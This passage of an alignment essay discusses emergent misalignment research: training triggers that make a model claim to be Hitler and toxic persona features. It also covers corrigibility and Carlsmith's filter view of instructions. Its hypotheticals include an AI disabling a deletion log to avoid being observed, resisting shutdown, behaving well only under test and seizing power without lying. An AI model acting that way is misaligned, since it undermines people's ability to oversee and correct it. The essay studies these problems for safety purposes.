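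One result does concern reading. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer, among thousands of harmless ones. The Hitler answers had a distinctive format, and when asked to use that format, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Developers sometimes try to prevent such effects by adding a sentence during training that makes the odd behaviour seem reasonable. Here the sentence was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Models trained this way almost never said they were Hitler when the sentence was absent afterwards, but nearly always did when it was present. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led them to say they were Hitler at substantial rates, although it means the opposite.

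The model had learned to respond to some feature of the sentence other than the instruction it contained. Boghossian and Wright's distinction fits this well, since the words triggered the behaviour without guiding it. The results varied greatly between training runs, and another sentence the researchers tried brought Hitler back only when the wording was very close. Even so, a developer who relied on a written prohibition could have triggered the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

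Researchers disagree about why the effects spread. Wang and colleagues looked for features, recurring patterns in a model's internal activity, that grew stronger after the bad training. The one that controlled misalignment most strongly was usually active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it a "toxic persona". They suggest that the model had learned to imitate many characters from ordinary text, and that training on bad advice strengthened the ones likely to give it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents and linked such features to stories about villains and domination.

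Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model turns into an evil character. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the model's internal representations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answer after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. Changing only the format, by rewriting medical advice as code or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average. When they merely told a model to act as an evil character, closeness to the training data made no difference.

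The two explanations could both be right. A model could contain features it learned from stories about villains, and training could strengthen them mainly for prompts close to the harmful examples. That would also explain the fishing trip. Either way, how far a change spreads depends on which requests the model represents as similar, and its trainers may not see the similarity. This is a practical form of the plus and quus problem. An office that trained its system on records of careless clerks might find that the carelessness spread to some requests but not others, with no obvious pattern. Developers could make Li and colleagues' measurements before training, which would help somewhat, but they would still have to think of the right requests to measure.

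### Reading a correction as a correction

Suppose the manager asks the system to stop cluttering the shared drive, and it responds by turning off the log that records what it deletes. That action doesn't show whether the system misread her request or had some motive for getting rid of the log.

The difference matters if she wants to correct the system. Explaining what she meant may help if the system misread her, but a system with a motive for working unobserved may understand her explanation perfectly and look for another way to avoid being observed.

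Even a system with no such motive has to interpret the correction. Suppose the manager finds that some drafts are gone and writes, "Don't delete things I might need." She means this as a general correction, but the system could take it as a remark about that folder, or as a rule covering only files it predicts she will open again, which was its original mistake. She can explain further, but each explanation is another instruction the system has to interpret. Her corrections help if the system already takes a complaint as evidence that it has misunderstood her, and that is also an interpretive disposition.

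The manager can restore the drafts from a backup or switch the system off, and the developer can retrain it. These corrections don't depend on the system reading anything, but a capable system could interfere with them. Demski and colleagues describe the disposition not to interfere, usually called corrigibility, as a kind of trust. A system trusts people in this sense if, given the chance to change what they do, it would prefer not to. It should neither prevent them from modifying it nor manipulate them into doing so. To have this preference about the manager's actions, the system must recognise what she is doing. If it mistakes her attempt to shut it down for a network fault, it may try to help by restoring the connection.

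Developers also have to notice that a correction is needed, and the usual tests may not reveal it. When only 5% of a model's training data was bad, Wang and colleagues found no misaligned answers in their tests, but the "toxic persona" feature had already become more active. Developers could therefore get an earlier warning by watching such features. But the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already studied misbehaving models, and they acknowledge that this made their task relatively easy.

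Tests would be even less informative if a model could tell when it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test would then fit both a disposition to do as people ask and a disposition to do so only during tests, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

### How exact the disposition has to be

If no source of protection is complete, it matters how much error people can tolerate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one of the writers of Claude's constitution, discusses this in an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He reads them as arguing that training gives AIs strange motives, and that a superintelligent AI pursuing even slightly wrong goals with all its power would leave nothing people value. Carlsmith accepts much of this for an AI that tries to shape the whole future by its own values. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that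 follow instructions safely, and that this leaves more room for error.

His example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from it in some other cases. Two people, Bob and Sally, may both care deeply about honesty but disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases. Even so, someone who trusts Sally to be honest in an unusual situation need not expect Bob to lie in it. An AI that cares about schmonesty may likewise refuse to deceive anyone in any situation it actually meets.

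The argument depends on what the AI does with the concept. Carlsmith contrasts recognising pictures of cats with making the most cat-like picture possible. A slightly wrong idea of a cat is usually good enough for the first task, but the second involves searching for whatever scores highest, which may be a picture that scores well only because the idea is wrong. Suppose the system on the shared drive considers 1,000 ways of tidying up and misjudges only 10, which it thinks the manager would accept but she would hate. If it rejects the plans it thinks she would hate and picks one of the rest for some unrelated reason, such as speed, it will rarely pick one of the 10. If it instead picks the plan it thinks she would like best, and it mistakenly rates one of those 10 highest, it will pick that plan every time.

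Carlsmith therefore wants instructions to work as a filter on actions. The AI checks whether each action follows its instructions, rather than trying to maximise how often it follows instructions over its lifetime. An AI that tried to maximise this might resist being switched off so that it could follow more instructions later. An AI that applies the filter will let people switch it off, even though it will then follow no more instructions.

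This is a good reply to the claim that a disposition must be exactly right, and it fits how people treat one another, since no clerk interprets every word exactly as the manager means it. But the filter gets harder to rely on when people also ask an AI to pursue a distant result, such as making as much money as possible over ten years. The AI then searches many plans for the most profitable one that passes the filter, and this search may lead it to plans the filter wrongly allows. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which people in the field call the nearest unblocked neighbour. For example, an AI forbidden to lie might find a way to seize power without lying. The prohibition may also carry too little weight against the goal, or so much that the AI becomes useless. His argument about schmonesty also does not cover an AI that behaves well in training only because it knows people are watching.

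Tolerance for error also depends on whether people can repair the damage. In a talk in September 2025, Carlsmith used the term "dangerous input" for a situation in which an AI has a real chance of disempowering humanity. Developers can't let an AI fail in such a situation and then retrain it, so good behaviour has to carry over from safer situations on the first try. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on this with AIs smarter than people, and he would restrict what AIs can do as well as what they are disposed to do. The manager can do this on a small scale by letting the system archive files but not delete them. It may still misread "old", but she will be able to get the contract back.
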